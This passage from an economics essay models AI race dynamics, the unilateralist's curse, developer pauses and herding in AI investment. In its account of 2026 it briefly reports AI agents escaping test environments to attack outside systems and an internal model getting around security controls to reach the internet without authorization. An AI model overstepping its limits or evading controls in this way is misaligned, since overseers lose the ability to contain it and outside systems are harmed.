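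These difficulties matter less for moderate accidents, which the bonds are mainly meant to cover. Investors could supply billions of dollars to compensate people harmed by a failed payment system or a malfunctioning agent. No realistic amount of bonds would cover a loss of several trillion dollars.

### How much would it be worth spending to reduce the risk?

If developers cannot pay for the largest losses and insurers cannot cover them, governments could fund safety work directly. The economic analysis in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives a baseline amount of more than 8 percent of GDP a year.

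A rough calculation shows how the figure can get so large. If people value their lives at $10 million each, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death within ten years is worth $100,000 to each person, or $10,000 a year. That is about 11 percent of annual GDP per person in the United States, which is roughly $90,000. The calculation assumes that spending could remove the risk entirely.

The answer depends on the probability of extinction and on how much of the risk the spending would remove. The table spreads the tournament's median estimates of extinction caused by AI by 2050 over the 28 years from 2022, and uses the same values for life and GDP.

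| Group | Chance of AI extinction by 2050 | Worth spending each year to remove all the risk | Worth spending each year to remove a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.03% | 0.12% of GDP | 0.012% of GDP |
| AI experts | 1.1% | 4.4% of GDP | 0.44% of GDP |

For a $30 trillion economy such as the United States, 0.012 percent of GDP is about $3.6 billion a year and 0.44 percent is about $130 billion. Even the superforecasters' low estimate could justify a substantial program if the money removed a tenth of the risk, but nobody knows how much risk a given amount of safety research removes. If the first few billion dollars achieved most of the possible risk reduction, or if researchers could not usefully spend more, the right budget would be far smaller than the value of the lives at stake.

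The calculation also leaves out disasters that people would survive. Including them would raise the amount worth spending. But if the safety measures delayed useful AI products, that delay would be part of their cost.

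## How competition between developers raises the risk they accept

A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused might still take too much risk if it feared losing to a rival. Several models describe this as a race in which developers give up safety to gain speed. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work for safety reasons, so researchers can now compare these models with what developers do.

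### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the losers' precautions do not affect the outcome.

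A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where teams do not care who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster. Dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, so when µ is large, skill usually decides the race and dropping precautions gains little.

Suppose there are two teams, µ is 2 and e is 1. If neither team knows either team's capability, a team that cuts safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/2. Winning is worth s, so the expected gain is εs/2. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/2. The gain never exceeds the loss, so both teams take full precautions and there is no disaster.

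If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a weak team knows it will probably lose, so it gives up little by making its AI less safe. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety at half its capability, and the stronger team always wins. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3, which leaves a one-in-three chance of disaster.

If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the leader must consider how close its rival is. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.4 and chooses a safety level of 0.6. The rival could then win by choosing a safety level just under 0.2, and it would prefer doing that to losing. The leader therefore cuts its safety level to 0.4, where the rival could win only by dropping all precautions. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is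 42 percent.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to this case and four others.

| Case | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
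| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row of the table, risk is lowest when developers don't know where they stand relative to their rivals. But frontier AI developers can learn how close their rivals are from benchmark scores and system cards. A developer that learns it is behind, or only narrowly ahead, has more reason to cut corners on safety, even though it has learned nothing new about the danger.

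Beyond that, the effect of information varies. When enmity is lower, as in the fourth row, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. More teams usually mean more danger, but if µ is 10 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 1.3 to 0.5 percent. This is because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be a weak team taking risks.

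### What the race model assumes

In this model, the winner takes everything, and teams choose their safety level only once. They cannot make agreements or observe and respond to one another's choices. Real developers can share a market for years, and they release new AI systems every few months.

The results also depend heavily on how much worse a disaster is than losing. A manager who values her own company's success at 100, a rival's success at 90 and human extinction at 0 has an e of only 0.1. If both teams know both capabilities and µ is 2, this lowers the chance of disaster from 42 to 5 percent. Shareholders with limited liability, who could lose their whole investment whether a rival wins or a disaster happens, have an e closer to 1.

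*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same race model to study one way of making defeat less harmful to the losers. A windfall clause is a promise by developers to share any enormous profits from AI. If such a promise lowered e from 1 to 0.5, the chance of disaster in the same case would fall from 42 to 23 percent. The promise would have to be believable, since the winner would later have a strong reason to break it.

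*To regulate or not* (2019) changes who suffers from an accident by placing the risk only on developers that ignore safety. These developers move faster and avoid the cost of precautions. If a race takes 60 steps and they move 1.5 times as fast, they finish in 40 rounds instead of 60. A careful developer might still win, because an accident could put its faster rival out of the race. This model fits a failed product better than a loss of control that harms everyone.

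*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Each game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Participants who fell behind turned to unsafe development, as weak teams do in the race model when they know their own capability. However, unlike AI developers, the participants had no colleagues, regulators or customers to answer to.

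### When danger makes restraint stable

People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Whether the comparison fits depends partly on how dangerous racing is.

Suppose two companies share a market worth $1 trillion. If they move at the same pace, each gets $500 billion. If only one races, it gets $800 billion and the other gets $200 billion. If either races, there is also a chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

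| What a company and its rival do | Expected payoff if racing has a 10% chance of disaster | Expected payoff if racing has a 50% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| The company races, its rival holds back | $720 billion | $400 billion |
| Both race | $450 billion | $250 billion |
| The company holds back, its rival races | $180 billion | $100 billion |

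With a 10 percent chance of disaster, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, so each company should race whatever its rival does. This changes once the chance passes 37.5 percent. At 50 percent, for example, a company should still race if its rival does, but should hold back if its rival holds back. Mutual restraint is then stable without a contract or a regulator, provided each company trusts the other to hold back.

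*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma comparison on similar grounds. It argues that racing increases several kinds of risk, that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. Together, these factors could make racing a bad choice even for a purely selfish developer.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time, up to a maximum, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed, slower pace. Once the more capable company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies face a hazard that could end all their profits. If the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is high, the only equilibria involve pacing, a form of restraint in which a leader stops at some point to let safety knowledge catch up. At intermediate levels, either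 can happen.

The hazard may have to be high before competing companies prefer to slow down. Suppose two companies' profits grow by 10 percent a year if both race, and safety advances at 40 percent of their top speed. If both stay level with safety, their profits grow by 4 percent a year and there is no risk. If the hazard of racing is constant, both prefer to stay level with safety only when that hazard exceeds 6 percent a year. The concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, or about 0.3 percent a year. Companies that accepted that estimate and cared only about profit would both rather race.

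The relevant hazard could be much higher than the risk of extinction, though, because a far smaller accident could lead governments to ban the companies' products. Fudenberg and Koh also note that restraint becomes easier if companies care about losses to others.

Their results on information are the reverse of those in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model. If companies can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a company that abandons it can build a longer lead before its rival notices. Teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so learning a rival's position can only change how much risk they take. Companies that can respond to one another can also use the information to check that a rival is still holding back.

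### How much speed does competition add?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three developers that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing developers reach the end in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. If they all followed the same rule, chosen to be best for the group, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent.

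On Gan's figures, developers race because waiting makes them more likely to lose the prize to a rival. A month's delay also makes the prize arrive later, but this reduces its value by only 0.25 percent. Each developer counts only a third of the hazard that its speed creates, since two-thirds of the loss falls on its rivals. Leaving aside the risk of losing to a rival, a month's delay would therefore be worthwhile to a developer if it reduced the cumulative hazard (the monthly hazard rates added together) by at least 0.0075. At racing speed, a month's delay would reduce it by 0.083, about 11 times as much.

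The contest's large role follows partly from the calculation's assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the contest's strength so that developers in the model put half their computing power into research. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent instead, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with over 90 percent before. In both cases, the contest accounts for a smaller share of the gap if it is removed after developers already count the full hazard. If the chance is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest makes the model fit the assumed speed.

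The common rule is also more drastic than it sounds. Because computing power doubles every six months in the model, halving the share that goes to research delays the finish only from 18 months to 22. By Gan's formula, a 69-month race requires cutting that share from 50 percent to less than 0.1 percent, which would nearly halt research.

If only one developer follows the rule, its rivals slow down partway, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Full openness works much better, because if every developer immediately published everything it learned about improving its models, none could get ahead and all would slow to the jointly chosen pace. Knowing that a rival is close can make a developer hurry, but a developer that has all of the rival's methods has no reason to. In practice, developers keep many findings private, and any they published would also help foreign rivals.

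### The unilateralist's curse

Developers might release a harmful model even if none of them cared about winning. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) considered a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. If each follows her own judgment, the group will act too often, because one overly optimistic member is enough for the action to be taken.

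Suppose releasing a model would do harm, with a true value of −1. Five developers estimate this value independently, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each then has a 16 percent chance of mistakenly judging the release beneficial and releasing the model. The chance that all five avoid the mistake is 0.84⁵, or 42 percent, so the chance that at least one releases the model is 58 percent.

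The table compares this with other ways of deciding, and with a beneficial model whose true value is +1.

| Who decides | Chance of releasing the harmful model | Chance of releasing the beneficial model |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 16% | 84% |
| Any of five developers | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 97% |
| All five together | 0.01% | 42% |

A developer can allow for the unilateralist's curse even if it has nobody to consult. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar tendency of auction winners to overpay. Suppose a developer at first thinks release is equally likely to be harmful or beneficial, then finds that it favors release while the other four oppose it. If it gives all five judgments equal weight, it should put the chance that release is beneficial below 1 percent. This reasoning works only if the others actually judged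 the model dangerous. They may have held back because they had nothing comparable to release.

The 58 percent figure also holds only if the developers' errors are independent. If all five relied on the same tests and made the same mistakes, the chance would fall back to 16 percent. A majority would then be wrong as often as a single developer, so agreement between them would offer little protection.

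Deferring to others also has drawbacks, and requiring all five to agree would block the beneficial model more often than not. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support a rule of conformity. The case for conformity is strongest for actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model that anyone can download.

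### What developers did in 2026

In February, before the year's most serious incidents, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Anthropic dropped an unconditional pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would now not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Over the summer, AI agents at several developers escaped test environments and attacked outside systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards, according to a statement in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company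 also shifted resources toward safety.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that outside experts estimated OpenAI had spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate the attack, which is little for a company of its size. The new controls were more expensive. OpenAI said they would add an average of 20 percent to the computing power needed for parts of its training, or $200 million for every $1 billion it would otherwise have spent on those parts.

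Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. The next day, Dario Amodei publicly argued for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because of the summer's attack. He wanted outside evaluators inside each company, common limits for developers in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments.

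Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, voiced support. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down.

OpenAI paused again later in September after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the pause covered training and evaluation of most of its capable models, and that OpenAI said it hurt the company competitively. Reuters reports that OpenAI also shelved its planned GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

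On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so it does not reduce what a developer gains by going faster.

Anthropic went further on November 30, when Amodei announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to improve security and alignment (making a model's aims match its developers'), and that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable.

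The delay took dozens of engineers off improving models and put them on safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up some of the lost time.

The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that society should limit how far AI can surpass human intelligence, and raise the limit as safeguards improve. They also defended competition, saying it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. A limit would need a common measure. OpenAI suggested measuring how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate this differently.

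### Are developers trapped by their rivals?

Competition leaves developers some choice, since Anthropic paused pretraining for six weeks without its rivals doing the same. The race model also allows some pauses, because a leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead. Anthropic's conduct looks similar, as its February policy reportedly made a pause depend on having a significant lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei describing six weeks as "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that account, the pause used up part of a typical lead but probably not all of Anthropic's.

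Amodei's proposals roughly indicate how much competition shortens the wait he will accept. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is 14 days, but he proposed 60 to 90 days at first for a law that would bind every leading developer, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. He is therefore willing to wait about four to six times as long if his rivals have to wait too. Part of the difference may be caution about a new rule, since he called the 14 days an experiment that Anthropic could later extend.

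Even a generous voluntary delay would do little to reduce the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model. If all three developers finished six weeks later, the chance would fall from 75 to about 72 percent. If one delayed and the others kept to their plans, it would fall to about 74 percent. Both results depend on Gan's very high starting estimate.

The timing of OpenAI's pauses suggests that developers also respond to evidence of danger. Both pauses came soon after its own systems misbehaved, and Amodei cited the summer's attack when he called for slower progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that start to see the hazard as higher can move from racing to restraint without any change in the rules. But the incidents also exposed OpenAI to lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. A company could pause to protect itself from these consequences while giving little weight to a catastrophe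 that would mostly harm other people.

Responding to incidents also works only for dangers that give a warning. The summer's attack did little economic damage, and developers had time to react. A developer that waits for evidence from its own systems will act too late if the first clear sign of a problem is a catastrophe.

Some critics think talk of danger and races mainly benefits AI companies. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get regulations that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok has replied that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, and lose influence when voters start paying attention. Amodei wants the rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier, which would spare small rivals, but he has left regulators to decide where the frontier begins.

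Developers could also profit from slowing down together, for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose three developers would each spend $50 billion on new models that brought in $30 billion of extra revenue apiece and left their market shares unchanged. Each would be $20 billion better off if they all skipped that round, but none would want to skip it alone. The journalist Reed Albergotti has argued that a slower pace would help laboratories show investors a path to profit. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, because competition authorities could treat it as a cartel. Self-interest can also be a reason to oppose a slowdown. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips developers use, disagrees that the industry should slow down.

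Developers can also use the threat of a rival as an excuse for speed, and those that help create this pressure are only partly trapped by it. Amodei argues that by staying near the front, Anthropic can start a "Race to the Top" in which other companies copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei (2026) admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that leading the field also accelerates it. The newsletter thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own racing pushes others to race, and that even its best safety practices are inadequate.

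Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent, to $106.45, on the day it announced the six-week delay. The rise suggests that shareholders did not expect the delay to cost the company much of its future profit. It does not prove that they welcomed slower development, because a broker recommended the shares and an index provider added them to its indexes on the same day.

Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if its security is still not good enough in January. If the company extended it by several months, it would probably lose its lead over at least one American rival. If it accepted that loss while its rivals kept training, the claim that competition leaves developers no choice would be much harder to defend.

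## Herding and self-serving belief

Developers also learn from one another, and sometimes draw the wrong conclusions. A company that sees two rivals release a risky new product may conclude that their tests found nothing alarming, and then trust its own worrying results less. Investors reason the same way when they see who else has bought shares. A group can therefore misprice a risk even if everyone in it behaves sensibly. People can also misprice a risk because the truth is unpleasant or accepting it would cost them money.

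### Information cascades

Suppose several AI companies decide, one after another, whether to let their agents make payments from customers' bank accounts. At first they all consider the feature equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each runs a private test that gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. Each company can see earlier companies' decisions but not their test results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the company tosses a coin.

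Suppose the feature is unsafe. The first company follows its own test, so there is a 30 percent chance that it releases the feature. If it does, the second company can tell that the first company's test was favorable. The second company then releases the feature too if its own test is favorable. If its test is unfavorable, the two results cancel out and it decides by coin toss.

If both companies release the feature, the third should release it too, whatever its own test found, because even after an unfavorable result it would estimate a 57 percent chance that the feature is safe. The fourth company learns nothing from the third's release, which would have happened either way, so it and every later company face the same choice and also release the feature.

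The chance that the first two companies both release the unsafe feature is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 2), or 19.5 percent. The chance that both hold back is 59.5 percent. Otherwise they disagree, and the third company decides as if it were the first. The industry therefore ends up releasing the unsafe feature about 25 percent of the time, which is 19.5 ÷ (19.5 + 59.5).

| Accuracy of each test | One company alone is wrong | The crowd settles on the wrong choice | The majority of 101 published results is wrong |
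|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 2% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | Less than 0.01% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | Less than 0.01% |

A crowd of companies, whatever its size, does only slightly better than a single company because it uses only the first few test results. The unilateralist's curse, by contrast, arises when companies do act on their own judgment.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gave this process its name. The economist Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year. In his example, 100 people choose in turn between two restaurants, and 99 of them have a tip favoring the better one. The first to choose has the misleading tip, and all 100 end up at the worse restaurant.

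Cascades break easily, which is how Bikhchandani and colleagues explained sudden changes of fashion. In the example, a single published test would make the next company follow its own result again, even if it was no more accurate than the private tests. Developers could therefore prevent cascades by publishing their test results along with their decisions. System cards do some of this, but a cascade can still form around whatever they leave out.

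Experience also breaks cascades if it comes quickly. If AI agents started emptying customers' accounts, the companies would soon find out. But a product with a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of causing a catastrophe will probably look like a safe one for many years, so a mistaken cascade about tail risk could last much longer than one about profits.

Stock markets are partly protected from herding because prices move as people trade. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $100 or nothing, and each trader has private information that is right 70 percent of the time. After one trader buys, the price rises to $70. A trader with bad news now values the share at $50 and sells, while one with good news values it at about $84 and buys. Both act on their own information, so later traders can learn from both trades. Romano's *Informational cascades in financial economics* reviews models in which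 cascades can still form in markets. This can happen if trading costs more than a trader's private information is worth.

A private funding round has less protection against herding. The company proposes a price and approaches investors over several weeks, and the later ones often know who has already agreed to invest.

### Following the crowd to protect a reputation

A fund manager may also follow the crowd while privately expecting it to be wrong. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their reputations may copy one another and ignore their own information.

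Suppose a manager thinks AI shares have a 60 percent chance of crashing. If she holds them and they crash, she is wrong along with everyone else and has a 10 percent chance of losing her job. If she sells and they rise, she is wrong alone and the chance is 50 percent. Overall, holding gives her a 6 percent chance of losing her job, and selling gives her a 20 percent chance. Holding is safer for her job unless she thinks a crash is at least 83 percent likely.

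Employers can have a good reason to treat managers this way. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, able managers tend to get the same accurate information, while poor ones get noise. A manager who agrees with her colleagues therefore looks more able, even if all of them turn out to be wrong. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in a comment on the paper that herding does not generally require able managers to share the same information. A manager who sees a colleague invest has reason to think the investment will succeed, and wants to appear to have had favorable information of her own.

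Concern for their reputation gives managers even less reason to act on a fear of AI catastrophe. A manager who sold AI shares for that reason in 2023 would have had to explain poor results to clients every year since. If the catastrophe did come and was severe enough, she would have no clients left to reward her for being right.

### Riding a bubble

Investors who know that a share is overpriced may hold it because they expect to sell before the crash. According to Levin's lecture notes *Bubbles and Crashes* (2006), theory rules out bubbles if all traders are rational and start from the same prior beliefs, even if their information differs. Under the usual argument for efficient markets, rational traders will also correct any bubble that less rational traders create.

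Abreu and Brunnermeier showed in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003) how this correction can fail. In their model, rational traders find out one after another that a share is overpriced, and none knows how many found out earlier. The bubble bursts once enough of them have sold, but no single trader can burst it. If 100 funds know about the bubble and it takes sales by 30 of them to burst it, a fund that sells on its own gives up further gains and hardly affects the price. A fund that waits until 30 others have sold misses the higher price.

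Each fund compares the gain from waiting with the expected loss from a crash. If the share rises by 2.5 percentage points a month more than cash and would lose half its value in a crash, the fund should keep holding it as long as the chance of a crash in the next month is below about 5 percent. These funds could end the bubble at any time if they agreed to sell together, unlike Shleifer and Vishny's traders, who ran out of their clients' money, or traders who can't act because of limits on short selling.

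News that everyone sees can serve as the signal to sell, so a small event may cause a crash out of proportion to what it reveals about the company.

The hope of selling early could also lead investors to underestimate the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a $100 share has a 1 percent chance of becoming worthless after an AI disaster, so the correct discount is $1. If every investor expects an 80 percent chance of selling in time, each will ask for a discount of only 20 cents. But someone has to own the shares when the disaster comes, so investors can't all be right about their chances.

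### How to tell these kinds of herding apart

All three explanations predict that investors will buy the same shares at the same time, so trading records alone cannot distinguish between them. The explanations differ on what investors privately believe and what would make those investors stop buying.

| Explanation | What the investor privately believes | What would change the investor's behavior |
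|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | The price is reasonable, since so many others have bought | A modest amount of new public evidence |
| Reputational herding | The price may be too high, but selling alone is bad for a career | Pay that does not depend on comparison with other managers |
| Riding a bubble | The price is too high, but will rise further before it falls | A sign that other investors are about to sell |

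An anonymous survey can show whether investors think the prices they pay are justified. If they do not, researchers could compare fund managers with people who invest their own money. People investing their own money have no employer to impress and so no reputational reason to herd, but they might still buy at inflated prices in the hope of selling before prices fall.

Bank of America surveys fund managers every month about their views and holdings. Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* reports on the survey of November 6 to 12, 2026, which covered 169 managers with $461 billion. The share who said companies were investing too much exceeded the share who said too little by a record 38 percentage points. Yet managers who held more technology shares than their benchmark still outnumbered those who held less by 12 points, down from 37 in October, the steepest one-month drop since June 2006.

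The managers who thought companies were investing too much may not have been the ones who held extra technology shares. If 50 percent thought companies were investing too much and 12 percent too little, the difference would be 38 points. If 30 percent held more technology shares than the benchmark and 18 percent held fewer, the difference would be 12 points. All of that 30 percent could come from the half who saw no overinvestment. So although the results seem to show managers holding shares they did not believe in, which would count against a cascade, they do not establish it. Bank of America would have to compare each manager's answers to find out.

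The managers may also have only recently changed their minds and still been selling. The share who called an AI bubble the most serious risk to the world economy rose from 23 to 34 percent in one month, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026). A month earlier, their main worry had been a disorderly rise in bond yields. Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה*, an Israeli account of the survey, reports that 39 percent called chip shares the most crowded trade, down from 82 percent in July.

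An index of chip shares fell 27 percent between early October and mid-November, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned during the slump. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, a highly visible event like his departure can prompt many investors to sell together. But the fall had begun weeks before, and the loss of a long-serving chief executive is real news about a company. Globes reports that Nvidia's shares partly recovered after it announced strong results, suggesting that investors were still paying attention to profits.

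### Laboratory valuations and capital spending

OpenAI's price rose quickly in 2026, though by less than the headlines suggest. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) gives a valuation of $730 billion in February and $852 billion in March. The February figure left out the new money investors were putting in. OpenAI had raised $122 billion by March, and adding this to $730 billion gives exactly $852 billion, so the two figures seem to describe the same price before and after the cash arrived.

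OpenAI next hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. As investors grew more doubtful about spending on data centers, it cut the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. In November it raised the first $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, still 47 percent above March's. If investors had simply been copying one another, OpenAI would probably not have had to lower its price.

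OpenAI's new valuation of $1.25 trillion depends on profits that do not yet exist. The company had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. At that rate, investors valued it at about 31 times its annual revenue. A profit of 4 percent a year on that valuation would be $50 billion. This is possible, since revenue had grown by half in one quarter, but a modest change in the expected growth rate would change the valuation by hundreds of billions of dollars.

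Anthropic's market value is harder to track because outlets count its shares differently. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, put the company at over $1.3 trillion on its first day of trading, well below the more common figure of about $2 trillion. An analyst quoted in The Korea Times thought some buyers might have feared missing a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. That fear could reflect any of the kinds of herding above, or just a belief that the company will do well.

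Just before the listing, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale. Most of these companies sell chips or computing power to AI developers, so they gain from Anthropic's spending as well as from its success. Their purchases are therefore weaker evidence of expert confidence than other investors might assume. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the developer's funding and the chipmaker's sales both rise by $10 billion without any customer paying for AI.

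The largest technology companies have also raised their capital spending together, and have borrowed much of the new money. Their spending is forecast to roughly double in 2026. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that the companies with the biggest data centers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025.

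The companies may have matched one another's spending for reasons other than herding. They may have seen the same rise in demand for AI, in which case they would have built more data centers even without knowing one another's plans. They may also have been competing, since a cloud provider without enough chips will lose customers to one that has them.

The first large cut in spending would provide a better test of why companies are spending, and 52 percent of the fund managers surveyed in November expected one within six months. In a cascade, one company's cut could make the others reexamine their own evidence, and several might soon follow. Executives protecting their reputations would also find it safer to cut after another company had. If competition was the main reason for the spending, at least one rival should keep building to win the customers the first company could no longer serve.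 But if everyone cut after demand fell, the test would reveal little.

### Overpriced profits and underpriced catastrophe

Central banks have warned that AI shares may be too expensive. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and that circular financing makes real demand for AI hard to measure. Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) reports that the bank also compared the boom to the dotcom bubble of the late 1990s. The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that the Bank of England still called valuations "stretched" on some measures, even though major share indexes had fallen by 4 to 6 percent in three months.

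These warnings are about profits and would be just as serious if AI were harmless. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) treats danger from the technology separately. It notes that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, and lists the consequences under cyberattacks and operational failures. It does not claim that share prices fail to reflect these dangers.

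The table shows how the two kinds of error can combine. In each case investors pay $100 for a share, based only on their profit forecasts, and the share becomes worthless after a catastrophe.

| True value if there is no catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe | Correct price | Investors who pay $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | 1% | $69.30 | Pay too much, almost entirely because they overestimate profits |
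| $100 | 10% | $90 | Pay too much, only because they ignore catastrophe |
| $150 | 10% | $135 | Pay too little, although they ignore catastrophe |

In the first case, the price would drop to $70 if investors corrected their profit forecasts. People would call that the end of a bubble, but only the remaining 70 cents of error would be evidence about catastrophe. In the last case, someone who believed that investors neglect catastrophe would be right but would lose money betting against the share.

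Evidence of a bubble may even weaken the case for expecting some kinds of catastrophe. If AI shares are too expensive because the technology will improve more slowly than investors expect, systems capable of escaping human control are probably further away. But shares can also be overpriced because competition will pass the gains on to customers, in which case the technology could still be as powerful and dangerous as anyone fears. Many internet companies failed after technology shares crashed in 2000, but the internet kept growing.

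A crash would also affect the risk. Developers with less money would train fewer large models, but they might cut safety research before they cut products.

### Groupthink

The investors and companies described so far all reason well from what they know, but *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models people who prefer not to believe bad news. In this model, people feel pleasure or dread today about what they expect to happen later, and they can choose to ignore or forget a warning. Denial makes them feel better but leads them to make worse decisions.

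Bénabou found that denial is contagious when it harms other people and limits itself when it helps them. Suppose an engineer learns that her company's safeguards probably will not work. If her colleagues accept the news, they will fix the problem and she has little to dread. If they ignore it, they will carry on with a dangerous product, and her future looks worse. Accepting the news herself would not prevent the harm and would only make her expect it, so she has more reason to ignore it too.

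A simplified version of the condition is that a person will ignore bad news if

s × (d + h × x) > k

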